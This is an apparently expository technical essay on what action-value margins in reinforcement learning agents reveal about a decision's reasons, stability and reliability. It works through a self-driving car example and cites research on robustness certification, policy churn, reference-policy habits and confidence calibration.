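The results are encouraging for reward bars but give less evidence about comparing actions. In Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so the improvement can't have come from a comparison with the runner-up. Participants with bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bars showed the numbers behind each choice but may have been poor forecasts of what would follow. Adding videos of the alternative action helped further in the COViz studies and in an earlier version of them (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*).

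Contrast can even make an explanation less helpful. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations that refer to another policy people already know. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. This result may not apply to explanations of one action, because a single lane change is easier to keep in mind than a whole policy.

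### Agents without named parts

Reward decomposition requires someone to name the parts of the reward before training. This is easy when the reward is already a sum of several objectives, as in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024). But many agents have only one reward. The pole-balancing agent earns 1 point for every step until it fails, and other agents earn points only for winning a game.

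Features can replace reward parts, but someone has to choose them too. Lin, Lam and Fern used 17 features for one version of their strategy-game agent and 131 for another. They argue that the effort is often reasonable because many applications already have meaningful features. Algorithms can also split a reward without prior knowledge, but Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier algorithms reduced performance by doing so. Someone would still have to name the parts an algorithm finds before a passenger could understand them.

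If an agent has already been trained on a single total reward, engineers could train a second network to predict each part of the reward under the agent's policy. These predictions would be an outside assessment of the choice, like action values for a PPO agent. They also might not add up to the agent's own Q-values, and when the lead is only 0.2, a small mismatch could produce a list of reasons in favour of moving left.

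Even when a part is correct, its name can mislead. The car's "safety" part counts only collisions, because the designers penalised nothing else under that heading. A passenger who hears that keeping the lane was better for safety may assume that this part also reflects how closely the car was following the lorry, but it does so only as far as the distance affects the risk of a collision.

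## What a close margin says about the stability of a decision

The passenger may know why keeping the lane scores 0.2 higher than moving left and still wonder how easily the choice could have gone the other way. That depends on what might have been different, since a decision can be stable against one change and unstable against another. The network's value estimates might contain errors, so that moving left is really the better action. The sensors might have given a slightly different reading. The engineers might have trained the network for another day, or trained a new one from scratch.

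### Errors in the value estimates

Suppose the true values are 10.0 for keeping the lane and 9.8 for moving left, and the network's estimate of each is off by less than 0.1. The estimate for keeping the lane is then above 9.9 and the estimate for moving left is below 9.9, so the network ranks them correctly. In general, the network chooses the best action as long as every error is smaller than half the action gap, because the best action's estimate is then too low by less than half the gap and the runner-up's is too high by less than half.

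The half-gap rule also applies to the gap between the network's own estimates. If they differ by 0.2 and every error is below 0.1, the action the network ranks first is the best one. For braking, half the gap is 3.0, so the top-ranked action is still the best one as long as every error is below 3.0.

Larger errors don't always cause a flip. If the network overestimates both actions by 0.3, the gap is still 0.2. What matters is how far the two errors differ, which depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose both errors follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ. The error in the gap then has the standard deviation

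σ_gap = σ √(2(1 − ρ))

and the probability that the top two actions swap places is

P(swap) = Φ(−gap / σ_gap)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the error in the gap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | about 4 in a million |
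| −0.9 | 0.19 | 15% |

A single network's errors in the two action values are probably positively correlated, because the same layers process the state for every action and both values depend on the car's later driving. A network that overestimates the return from the road ahead will tend to overestimate the values of both keeping the lane and moving left. For errors of this size, the 8% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

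To check whether a decision is stable, engineers could train several networks and measure how much the gap between the top two Q-values varies between them. Measuring how much each Q-value varies separately would be misleading, because the values can rise and fall together without changing the gap. Neither measurement reveals an error that all the networks share, such as too high a Q-value for driving over a ladder.

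### What a flip costs

An 8% chance of choosing the wrong action is less serious than it sounds if the values are right, because one flip loses only the gap in value, which is 0.2 for the car. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) used this idea to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. Rough estimates are good enough to rank the actions correctly when the gap is wide, and ranking them wrongly does little harm when it is narrow.

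His proof starts with a single state. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the agent can choose wrongly only where the true gap is at most 2ε, and a wrong choice loses at most 2ε. The average loss from one decision is therefore at most 2ε times the share of states whose gap is between 0 and 2ε. For example, if errors never exceed 0.1 and 5% of states have a gap of 0.2 or less, the average loss is at most 0.01.

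Farahmand then assumes that near ties become rare in a regular way as the gap shrinks:

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c t^ζ

The constants c and ζ describe the task. A larger ζ means fewer near ties, while ζ = 0 with c = 1 means that the assumption rules nothing out. Under this assumption, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy satisfies

loss ≤ 2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ)

where C allows for the later decisions and for the possibility that a worse policy leads the agent into different states. When ζ = 0, halving the largest error halves this limit. When ζ = 1, halving the error reduces the limit to a quarter.

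He also simulated an agent on a row of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. After k rounds of updates, the largest error was roughly proportional to 0.95^k, but the loss was roughly proportional to 0.95^(1.85k). If both trends held exactly for 100 rounds, the error would fall to 0.6% of its starting level and the loss to 0.008%.

The theorem covers only tasks with two actions, although the argument about a single state works for any number of actions. It also concerns average losses, so it doesn't rule out a large loss in a state where the estimates are unusually bad.

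Repeated flips reduce the value more. If the designers deduct 0.2 for every lane change and sensor noise makes the car change lanes every second, the car loses 2.0 over an endless drive, a fifth of the drive's value.

The argument also doesn't help when the estimates are badly wrong. In the ladder example, a little noise would have saved the car by tipping it into the left lane, so a decision's stability is not a reliable measure of its safety.

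### Changes in the input

Suppose the car's radar misjudges the distance to a lorry ahead. Let L be the most that any Q-value can change for each metre of difference in that distance. An error of δ metres can lower the value of keeping the lane by at most Lδ and raise the value of moving left by at most Lδ. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2Lδ, and the choice can't flip while

δ < gap / (2L)

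The right-hand side is the safe radius. If L is 0.05 per metre, the safe radius is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 metres for keeping the lane rather than moving left, and 60 metres for keeping it rather than braking. The safe radius is easier to interpret than the gap because it is in metres. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, because rescaling the reward changes the gap and L by the same factor.

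The car may well tolerate a larger error than the safe radius. If the value of keeping the lane falls by 0.05 for every metre that the lorry is closer and the value of moving left stays the same, the two actions tie when the lorry is 4 metres closer. If both values fall by 0.05 per metre, their order never changes, just as it doesn't change when errors in the estimates affect both actions equally.

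Calculating the radius requires a value for L. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) derives one for exactly calculated Q-values from the smoothness of the task:

L = L_r + γ C L_P

L_r is the fastest rate at which the reward changes with the state, L_P is the same rate for the next-state probabilities, and C is a limit on the size of the values. If the car's reward and next-state probabilities each change by at most 0.005 per metre, values never exceed 10 and γ is 0.9, then L = 0.005 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.05.

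However, a network's estimates can change much faster than the exact values. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, tested ordinary DQN agents on Atari games while an attacking program altered the image. The agents' scores collapsed, even though the program could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range, which is hard for a person to see.

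Nie and colleagues therefore built a limit on L into the network itself. In their design, called SortRL, no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. L is then 1, and the safe radius is at least half the margin between the top two scores. The average game scores were:

| | DQN, clean image | DQN, changes up to 1/255 | SortRL, clean image | SortRL, changes up to 1/255 | SortRL, changes up to 5/255 |
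|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 30 | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,318 |

The share of actions that provably could not flip under any change of up to 1/255 was at least 99.69% for SortRL in all four games and 0% for DQN. A low share doesn't prove that the actions are fragile. The share was also 0% for an A3C agent that kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points in RoadRunner under the same attack and lost none in Pong. Many of that agent's actions evidently held, although the method could not prove that they would.

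SortRL's margins mean something different from the car's action gap. The network learns to imitate an ordinary agent's actions rather than to estimate Q-values, and an extra term in its training objective pushes the top two scores apart. A wide margin in such a network means that the decision is hard to flip, but the agent might lose almost nothing by taking the runner-up. A passenger who saw the scores would need to know whether they were Q-values or scores trained this way.

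Limiting L can also reduce performance. In two classic control tasks, SortRL earned slightly less reward than the agent it imitated on unaltered input. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports a similar trade-off, with smaller limits giving policy networks more protection against noise, disturbances and attacks but reducing their performance. A low limit makes it hard for a network to represent decisions that should change abruptly, for instance when a traffic light turns red.

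### Guarantees from added noise

*CROP* (2021) calculates a safe radius for each state without needing a special network. It takes an existing network, adds random noise to the input many times and averages each action's Q-value over the noisy copies. These averages change gradually with the input even if the network's own output jumps. *CROP* then calculates the radius from the averages of the best action and the runner-up.

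The proof in *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) shows how this works. First, the method rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. It then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, and multiplies by the standard deviation σ of the noise. The result can't change by more than 1 for each unit of change in the input, so L is again 1 and the half-gap rule gives

radius = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(average for best action) − Φ⁻¹(average for runner-up)]

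Suppose the noise on the lorry's distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the averaged values are still 10.0, 9.8 and 4.0, and the possible range is 0 to 20. The rescaled averages are then 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20, which give a guaranteed radius of about 0.13 metres against moving left and 4.2 metres against braking. These radii are far smaller than the earlier 2 and 60 metres because this method assumes nothing about how smooth the network is.

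More noise raises σ in the formula, but it also blurs the differences between situations, so the agent acts less well. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe this trade-off for guarantees about a whole run. These guarantees limit how much return an attacker can take from the agent, whichever actions flip. The attacker has a total budget τ, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all steps. If the agent reaches a given return with probability at least p when there is only random noise, its probability under attack is at least

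Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

With p = 95%, an attacker whose budget equals σ can reduce the guarantee to 74%, and one with twice that budget can reduce it to 36%. Wang and colleagues observe that the guaranteed return falls quickly towards zero as the budget grows. Their training method, CAMP, increases the safe radius of individual decisions, and they report up to twice the guaranteed return of earlier methods. Like SortRL, CAMP trains a separate network to imitate an ordinary one, so the acting network's margins don't measure lost return either.

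A guarantee about the return is more useful to the passenger than one about a single action. Switching between actions of nearly equal value hardly affects the return, so an agent could switch many times and still satisfy the guarantee.

Some agents allow for possible sensor error when choosing an action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have, given a limit on the input error, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose again that the Q-value of keeping the lane falls by 0.05 for every metre that the lorry is closer, while the Q-value of moving left stays the same. If the lorry could be up to 5 metres closer than the radar reports, keeping the lane is worth at least 9.75 and moving left at least 9.8. This agent would move left, although the ordinary Q-values are 10.0 for keeping the lane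 and 9.8 for moving left. An explanation that used the ordinary values would rank the two actions in the wrong order.

### Further training

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so learning about one state can change the action values in many others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this changes the greedy action. The study compared each network with a copy from one update earlier, using states from the agent's stored experience in 15 Atari games.

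A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded steps. More than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, guessed how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000. At DoubleDQN's rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in an average state about a million times.

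The flips continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where the agent was playing almost perfectly, about 5% of states still flipped at each update. Another day of training might therefore change the car's choice of the left lane.

The stability of a decision depends partly on the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Within the same training method, Schaul and colleagues found less churn where gaps were larger, and a training rule that enlarges the gap reduced churn substantially. They also studied Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, because it has so few states that they could calculate the true values. Late in training, flips were concentrated in states where the true gap was zero, such as when the ball was still high and the paddle had plenty of time. Flips became increasingly rare in states where the choice mattered.

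This agrees with Farahmand's argument that flips should mostly happen where they lose little value. The true gaps in the Atari games are unknown, but steady scores suggest that most of the flips there lost little value too. R2D2 was also given three copies of every action to test whether the agents were merely switching between buttons that do the same thing, but the flips did not concentrate on switches between copies.

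Churn can also switch actions back and forth rather than gradually replace one with another. In Skiing, networks one update apart differed almost as much as networks 100 updates apart, which suggests that many actions flipped back and forth. In Gravitar, the changes accumulated. To find out how settled the car's lane choice is, engineers could check how many saved copies of the network rank the actions. If moving left comes first in 40 of the last 100 copies, "the car prefers to keep its lane" is true of the copy in the passenger's car but false of those 40, so the preference isn't settled.

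Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn can be useful during training because it makes the agent try different actions. Many DoubleDQN agents learned well without deliberate random actions after an initial phase. But performance collapsed in most games when the agent also chose its actions using an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates.

Later work has emphasised the harm churn does. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that changes in the values accumulate over successive updates and flip more and more greedy actions. They argue that these changes distort later updates, which then cause more churn. Their method, CHAIN, penalises the network for changing its output on a separate set of states while it learns from the current ones. It reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores in five simplified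 Atari games.

The two findings are compatible. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates preserved most of churn's benefit for exploration, so agents seem to need far less churn than they have.

Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO, SAC and TD3. PPO limits how far an update can change the probabilities of actions, but it enforces the limit only on the states in the current batch, so the probability margin in other states can shift unchecked. CHAIN usually helped these agents as well. With networks four times the normal width, for example, it raised PPO's average score for a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917. However, scores fell in a few maze tasks with recorded data.

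Retraining from scratch is a more severe test than continuing to train. Suppose the errors of the car's present network and its replacement are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each action. Each network then has an 8% chance of ranking moving left above keeping the lane, and the two networks disagree about 14% of the time. In practice, retraining can change much more than a near tie. Schaul and colleagues show three runs of the same agent in Freeway with different random seeds. One learned to play well and two scored nothing. The failed runs had much less churn than the successful one, so a network can have stable choices without playing well.

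### Searching for the nearest flip

One can also test whether a small change in the situation would flip a decision by making the change and seeing what the policy does. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically for deterministic policies. The user first describes each state with a few variables, such as a taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the number of steps needed to turn one into the other, where each step changes a number by 1 or replaces one category with another.

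The algorithm is a breadth-first search, meaning that it checks all the nearest states before moving further out:

1. It starts from the state in question and records the policy's action there.
2. It checks every state one step away.
3. If the policy chooses the same action in a state, the algorithm adds that state to the region of unchanged action and later checks its neighbours too.
4. If the policy chooses a different action, the algorithm records a flip and does not search beyond that state.

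The search returns the connected region in which the action stays the same, along with the flips at its edge. The nearest flips are counterfactual explanations. For the car, the variables might be the distance to the lorry, in steps of 5 metres, and whether the left lane is free. If the lorry is 40 metres away and the value of keeping the lane falls by 0.05 for each metre closer the lorry is, the search shows that the car would move left with the lorry at 35 metres.

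The search needs only the policy's chosen actions, so it works for a PPO agent as well as for one with Q-values. It is also exact, whereas a safe radius is usually an underestimate. However, it must query the policy for every state in the region and along its edge. For large problems, a shorter version stops once it has found all the nearest flips, without mapping the rest of the region.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, and on MiniGrid, where an agent crosses a small room to reach a goal. They used DQN agents at three stages of training in Taxi and a PPO agent in MiniGrid:

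| Situation | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi at the passenger's location, untrained agent | drives into a wall | 9 |
| The same, half-trained agent | picks up the passenger | 3 |
| The same, fully trained agent | picks up the passenger | 3 |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger, half-trained agent | drives the wrong way | 1 |
| The same, fully trained agent | drives the right way | 125 |
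| MiniGrid, agent lined up with the goal | moves forward | 16 |
| MiniGrid, agent in another position | moves forward | 2 |

A region of 3 states is a good sign for the pickup. The states differ only in the destination, which doesn't matter yet. If the taxi or the passenger were anywhere else, picking up would be the wrong action, so a competent agent has to be this precise. Driving towards the passenger is right in many situations, and the fully trained agent does so in a connected region of 125 states, a quarter of the total. The half-trained agent's region of 1 state means that any single step would have changed its action.

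The safe-radius formula helps to explain why a small region can mean either a near tie or a clear preference. The radius is small if the gap is small, but also if the Q-values change quickly with the state. Moving the taxi one cell away from the passenger turns a pickup from the best action into a useless one, so the region would be small even if the gap were wide. The size of the region alone can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing it with the action gap might.

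Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the region of 2 states in MiniGrid as a sign of fragility, because almost any change of position or direction makes the agent turn instead of moving forward. This seems reasonable, since moving forward in an open room shouldn't depend on exact position and direction the way picking up an object does. But they did not measure how much longer the agent would take to reach the goal after turning. If it would take only a step or two more, the fragility has little effect on the agent's performance.

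A large region doesn't guarantee that the nearest flip is far away either. For the fully trained taxi's correct move, the nearest flip is one step away, just as it is for the pickup. The two decisions are equally stable when judged by the smallest change that would alter the action, even though one region has about 40 times as many states as the other.

The count also depends on how the user describes the states. Suppose the car keeps its lane whenever the lorry is more than 36 metres away, and its radar reaches 100 metres. If distance is the only variable, the region contains 13 states in steps of 5 metres and 64 in steps of 1 metre. The search can also include impossible states in a region or report them as flips. In Taxi, for example, only 404 of the 500 combinations can occur. A passenger would learn more from "the car would have moved left if the lorry had been 5 metres closer" than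 from the number of states, provided the lorry could have been there.

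## What a wide margin can mean

Braking scores 6.0 lower than keeping the lane, so the passenger will probably conclude that braking would have been a serious mistake. She is right if braking would have reduced the car's reward by about that much. But the display could show the same margin because of a habit the agent acquired in earlier training, a training rule that spreads the scores apart, or a mistaken estimate.

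### Checking the margin against the outcome

The most direct check is a counterfactual rollout that starts with braking, in which engineers add up the rewards the car actually receives. Traffic varies from run to run, so they need many runs of each action. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5, then with 100 runs of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/100), or about 0.7, which is small enough to confirm a margin of 6.0. Confirming that moving left is 0.2 worse would take about 5,000 runs of each action. Wide margins therefore take far fewer runs to check than narrow ones, provided that the simulator includes the dangers that matter.

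In *Seek Before You Move*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build such a comparison into the training of an agent that follows written directions through a building. Before moving, the agent can look left, ahead and right. Whenever it looks during training, the simulator copies the situation and starts a second run in which the agent must move without looking. The agent earns extra reward if looking brought it closer to its goal than moving immediately did. The agent completed 68.5% of 613 test routes when trained with this reward and 65.1% when trained without it, so even short forced runs can provide useful information about a choice.

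If the measured loss is much smaller than the margin, the engineers still have to find out why. The possible causes leave different traces, although several can be at work in the same state:

| Source of the wide margin | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference in outcome | Force the runner-up many times and measure the reward | The loss is about as large as the margin |
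| Habit from earlier training | Subtract the preference that the earlier policy already had | Little of the margin remains, or it changes sign |
| Artefact of the training rule | Compare margins with measured losses in many states | The margins are too wide by a factor that follows from the rule |
| Confident error | Make the same comparison and count how often the agent tried the runner-up | The mismatch is irregular, and often largest for rarely tried actions |

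If a policy outputs probabilities, engineers first have to multiply the log ratio of the top two probabilities by the temperature to put the margin in units of reward.

### Habits from a reference policy

Engineers often train a policy to imitate people first, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, they add a penalty for departing from the imitating policy, known as the reference policy. The penalty helps preserve useful behaviour, but it also preserves habits.

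In a single state, the second stage maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / ρ(a)]

where π(a) is the new policy's probability for action a and ρ(a) is the reference policy's. The temperature τ sets the weight of the penalty, and the Q-values include the penalties that the agent expects to pay later. Consider moving a tiny amount of probability from action a₂ to action a₁. If this raised the total, the policy could not be the best one, and if it lowered the total, moving probability the other way would raise it. At the best policy, a little extra probability must therefore be worth the same on either action:

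Q(a₁) − τ log [π(a₁) / ρ(a₁)] = Q(a₂) − τ log [π(a₂) / ρ(a₂)]

Rearranging gives

log [π(a₁) / π(a₂)] = [Q(a₁) − Q(a₂)] / τ + log [ρ(a₁) / ρ(a₂)]

The first term on the right is the same as for a softmax policy. The second term, the habit, comes from the reference policy and is zero only if that policy gave both actions the same probability.

Suppose the engineers first trained the car on recordings of drivers who, in traffic like this, moved left 90% of the time, kept their lane 5% of the time and braked 5% of the time. Moving left is still worth 9.8 and keeping the lane 10.0, and the temperature is 1. The log probability ratio of moving left to keeping the lane is then −0.2 + log (0.90 / 0.05) = −0.2 + 2.89 = 2.69. Although moving left has the lower value, the car is about 15 times more likely to move left than to keep its lane, with probabilities of 94% and 6%.

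A lower temperature weakens the penalty and so reduces the influence of the habit. At a temperature of 0.1, moving left is still about 2.4 times as likely as keeping the lane, but at 0.05, keeping the lane is about 3 times as likely as moving left. The two actions are equally likely at about 0.07, so the same values and recordings can produce a margin in either direction, depending on the temperature.

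*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) studies this formula in language-model agents. These agents work through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control program that present a task to the model and carry out its outputs. The paper combines value and habit into one score, Q(a) + τ log ρ(a). This score is 9.69 for moving left and 7.00 for keeping the lane. The paper proves that the probabilities of an optimal policy determine only the differences between these scores.

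Watching the agent is therefore not enough to separate habit from value. The car would show the same preference for moving left under a reference policy that treated the two actions alike, provided that moving left were worth 2.69 more than keeping the lane. The proof is by construction. One can pick any reference policy that gives every action some probability, subtract its contribution from the scores, and calculate rewards that would produce the remaining values.

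Engineers who have kept the reference policy can separate its influence from the difference in value. They give it the same input as the car, find a log ratio of 2.89 and subtract this from the car's 2.69. The result, −0.20, multiplied by the temperature, is the difference in value. It is negative, so the car favours moving left only because the reference policy did. The input has to be identical because, as Mu and colleagues point out, presenting the task differently can change the reference policy's probabilities too.

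This calculation assumes that training reached the best policy. Mu and colleagues tested how close training comes, using a small language model on simple web tasks for which they could calculate the best policy exactly. Training reduced the average squared error in the model's scores by 69% to 90%, depending on the harness. For the car, an error of a few tenths could change the sign of the −0.20, so the subtraction would not reliably identify the better action, but it would still show that habit accounts for most of the margin.

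In another experiment, they found a habit that subtracting the reference policy would miss. The web agent reads a list of fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. The researchers reversed the order of the fields but kept their contents, the rewards and the reference policy's preferences the same, so the best decision in every state was unchanged. But the model's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the available actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%), while reassigning the codes for the actions reduced success to between 57% and 68%. Some of the model's preferences evidently depended on the layout it had trained with. Engineers can look for such habits by changing an irrelevant detail of the input and checking whether the margin persists.

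### The pull of repeated actions

Language models can also learn to repeat whichever action occurs most often in their prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls this frequency bias and measures it in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The model had to choose among ten buttons with different average rewards, which it was not told. The researchers wrote histories of button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded which button the model chose next.

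The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and its choices became more certain as the number of repetitions grew. The largest, with 27 billion, chose it only 14% of the time, and its choices became less certain with more repetitions. A hundred presses give a better estimate of a button's average reward than one, but they are a reason to press it again only if that average is high. If the margin grows with the number of repetitions while the average reward stays low, reward can't explain the growth.

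Schmied and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original model. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high in histories with many repetitions. The penalty may have preserved part of the habit, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that training included few such repetitive histories.

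### Training rules that widen the gap

Some training rules widen the action gap on purpose, because a wider gap can withstand larger errors before the top two actions swap places. Bellemare and colleagues call them gap-increasing operators. One of them, advantage learning, goes back to Leemon Baird. It changes the value towards which Q-learning moves its estimate:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − β [max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

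The part before the minus sign is the ordinary Q-learning target. The bracket is the difference between the value of the best action in the state and the value of action a, and β is a parameter with 0 ≤ β < 1. The rule leaves the best action's target unchanged and subtracts more from the targets of actions with lower values.

Suppose the values are exact and β is 0.9. Moving left starts at 9.8, trails by 0.2 and loses 0.18, which lowers it to 9.62. It now trails by 0.38, so the next update lowers it to about 9.46. The decline slows down and stops when the gap reproduces itself. If g is the ordinary gap and G the final one, then

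G = g + βG, so G = g / (1 − β)

With β = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as wide. The value of keeping the lane stays at 10.0, while moving left settles at 8.0 and braking at −50. A greedy car drives exactly as before. During learning, the rule can temporarily lower the value of the best action if another action is ranked first. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the best action still ends up first when the agent can represent the values exactly.

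The gap of 2.0 overstates what the car would lose by moving left once, which is still 0.2. If the car used a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, the passenger would see probabilities of 88% and 12% instead of 55% and 45%. Engineers who know the rule can multiply the gap by 1 − β to recover the original. Others can compare the gaps with the measured losses, which would be consistently about a tenth as large across states.

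A related rule, the consistent Bellman operator, is harder to undo because it widens some gaps more than others. It assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take that action again. If the action leaves the state unchanged with probability p, the rule multiplies its gap by 1 / (1 − γp). With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1 for an action that always changes the state and 10 for one that never does. The runner-up can therefore change even though the best action doesn't. Suppose waiting trails the best action by 0.2 and never changes the state, while reversing trails by 1.0 and always does. The gap for waiting grows to 2.0 and the gap for reversing stays at 1.0, so reversing becomes the runner-up. The wider gap can still be interpreted, since 2.0 is what the agent would lose by waiting forever. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether the gaps in advantage learning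 can be interpreted in a similar way.

Wider gaps can make agents better. In tests on 60 Atari games, advantage learning, which widens the gaps, scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the mean was 27.0%. As with SortRL, a wide gap in such an agent may therefore indicate that the choice is more stable, but not that the alternative would lose more reward.

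### Confident errors

Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Suppose keeping the lane is worth 10.0 and moving left 9.8, and each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal probability. The true maximum is 10.0, but the larger of the two estimates averages 10.45, since the maximum is more likely to select an estimate that is too high. If moving left were worth only 8.0, its estimate could never exceed the one for keeping the lane, and the average would be 10.0. Bellemare and colleagues note that the bias is strongest when the Q-values are close together.

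Overestimation changes the margin only if it raises some actions' values more than others. Suppose one action leads to a near tie like this one, and another leads to an equally good state with one clearly best action. With γ = 0.9, the first action looks about 0.4 better than the second, a false lead twice the size of the car's real lead of 0.2.

Bellemare and colleagues suspect that gap-increasing rules reduce this bias by making near ties rarer. When they compared the values that different agents assigned to the same game of Space Invaders, the agents trained with these rules had much wider action gaps than DQN, and lower, more realistic values. In a real network, some of the extra width may therefore come from correcting an error rather than being an artefact.

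Actions that the agent has rarely tried can produce much larger false margins. Suppose the car stores its values in a table, with a learning rate of 0.5, and rates moving left at 9.8. It moves left once, another driver swerves into it, and that experience gives the move a value of −10. The estimate drops halfway to that value, to −0.1. If the car never explores, it will not move left in that state again, so nothing will correct the estimate. The passenger would see a margin of 10.1 that comes from a single accident. A neural network also learns from similar states, which may correct the estimate or make it worse.

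Schmied and colleagues found that language models often leave actions untried. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models 65%. They tried hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. Of the seven ways of encouraging exploration that the researchers compared, having the models press every button once at the start improved results the most. It brought the largest model close to UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. The largest model could evidently compare the buttons once it had information about them all.

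Even when the largest model could calculate the uncertainty, it usually didn't act on it. When the researchers told it to work out the UCB scores before choosing, it identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. If an explanation had listed the model's calculated scores, the button with the highest score would often not have been the one it pressed.

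### Whether margins predict success

The September 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found that three existing navigation agents, NaVILA, StreamVLN and Aux-Think, were about as certain when they began to go wrong as when they were on the right path. The researchers took 100 failed routes and found the stretch where each agent first strayed from an expert's route. They then measured the probability margin and the entropy there and on the matching stretch of the expert's route. Both measures were similar on the two stretches. If wide margins usually reflected sound decisions, they should have been rarer where the agents began to stray.

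The comparison has two limits. On the successful stretches, the researchers moved the agent along the expert's route instead of letting it find its own way. They also calculated each action's probability from its average log probability per token (a short piece of text). This made commands of different lengths comparable, but it can shrink the margins. If two commands of eight tokens differ by 4 in total log probability, one is about 55 times likelier than the other. After averaging, the difference is only 0.5 and the ratio about 1.6. Averaging may have hidden some of the difference between good and bad stretches.

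Even a correct margin may not predict success, because it compares two actions and does not measure the agent's overall prospects. On black ice, keeping the lane might have a value of −40 and braking −46. The margin would be 6.0, as on a dry road, but the car would crash either way. When two good routes are nearly tied, the margin is small but the agent is likely to succeed. To test whether margins are accurate, researchers would have to collect decisions with a margin of, for example, about 2 and check whether forcing the agent to take the second-best action lowers the return by about 2 on average.

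Researchers more often study whether confidence is calibrated to success. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) define a robot's confidence as calibrated if it matches the robot's success rate. For example, the robot should succeed in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence. A weaker requirement is that successes tend to have higher confidence than failures. AUROC is a common measure of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and random confidence scores give 0.5 on average.

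In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) measured the AUROC for OpenVLA, a model trained by imitation to control a robot from camera images and written instructions. At each step the model chooses seven numbers that define a movement, and Godwin used the probability of the least certain one. In 100 simulated tests, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Godwin then retrained the model on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, aiming for action probabilities at least 0.2 higher on average in the successful attempts. This raised the AUROC to 0.73, while the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

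After this retraining, a high probability partly reflects how much the situation resembles earlier successes, so it is a poorer guide to how far the chosen action leads the runner-up. A simple classifier using the original model's internal state reached 0.64 without changing how the robot acted. There were too few tests to establish that retraining was better.

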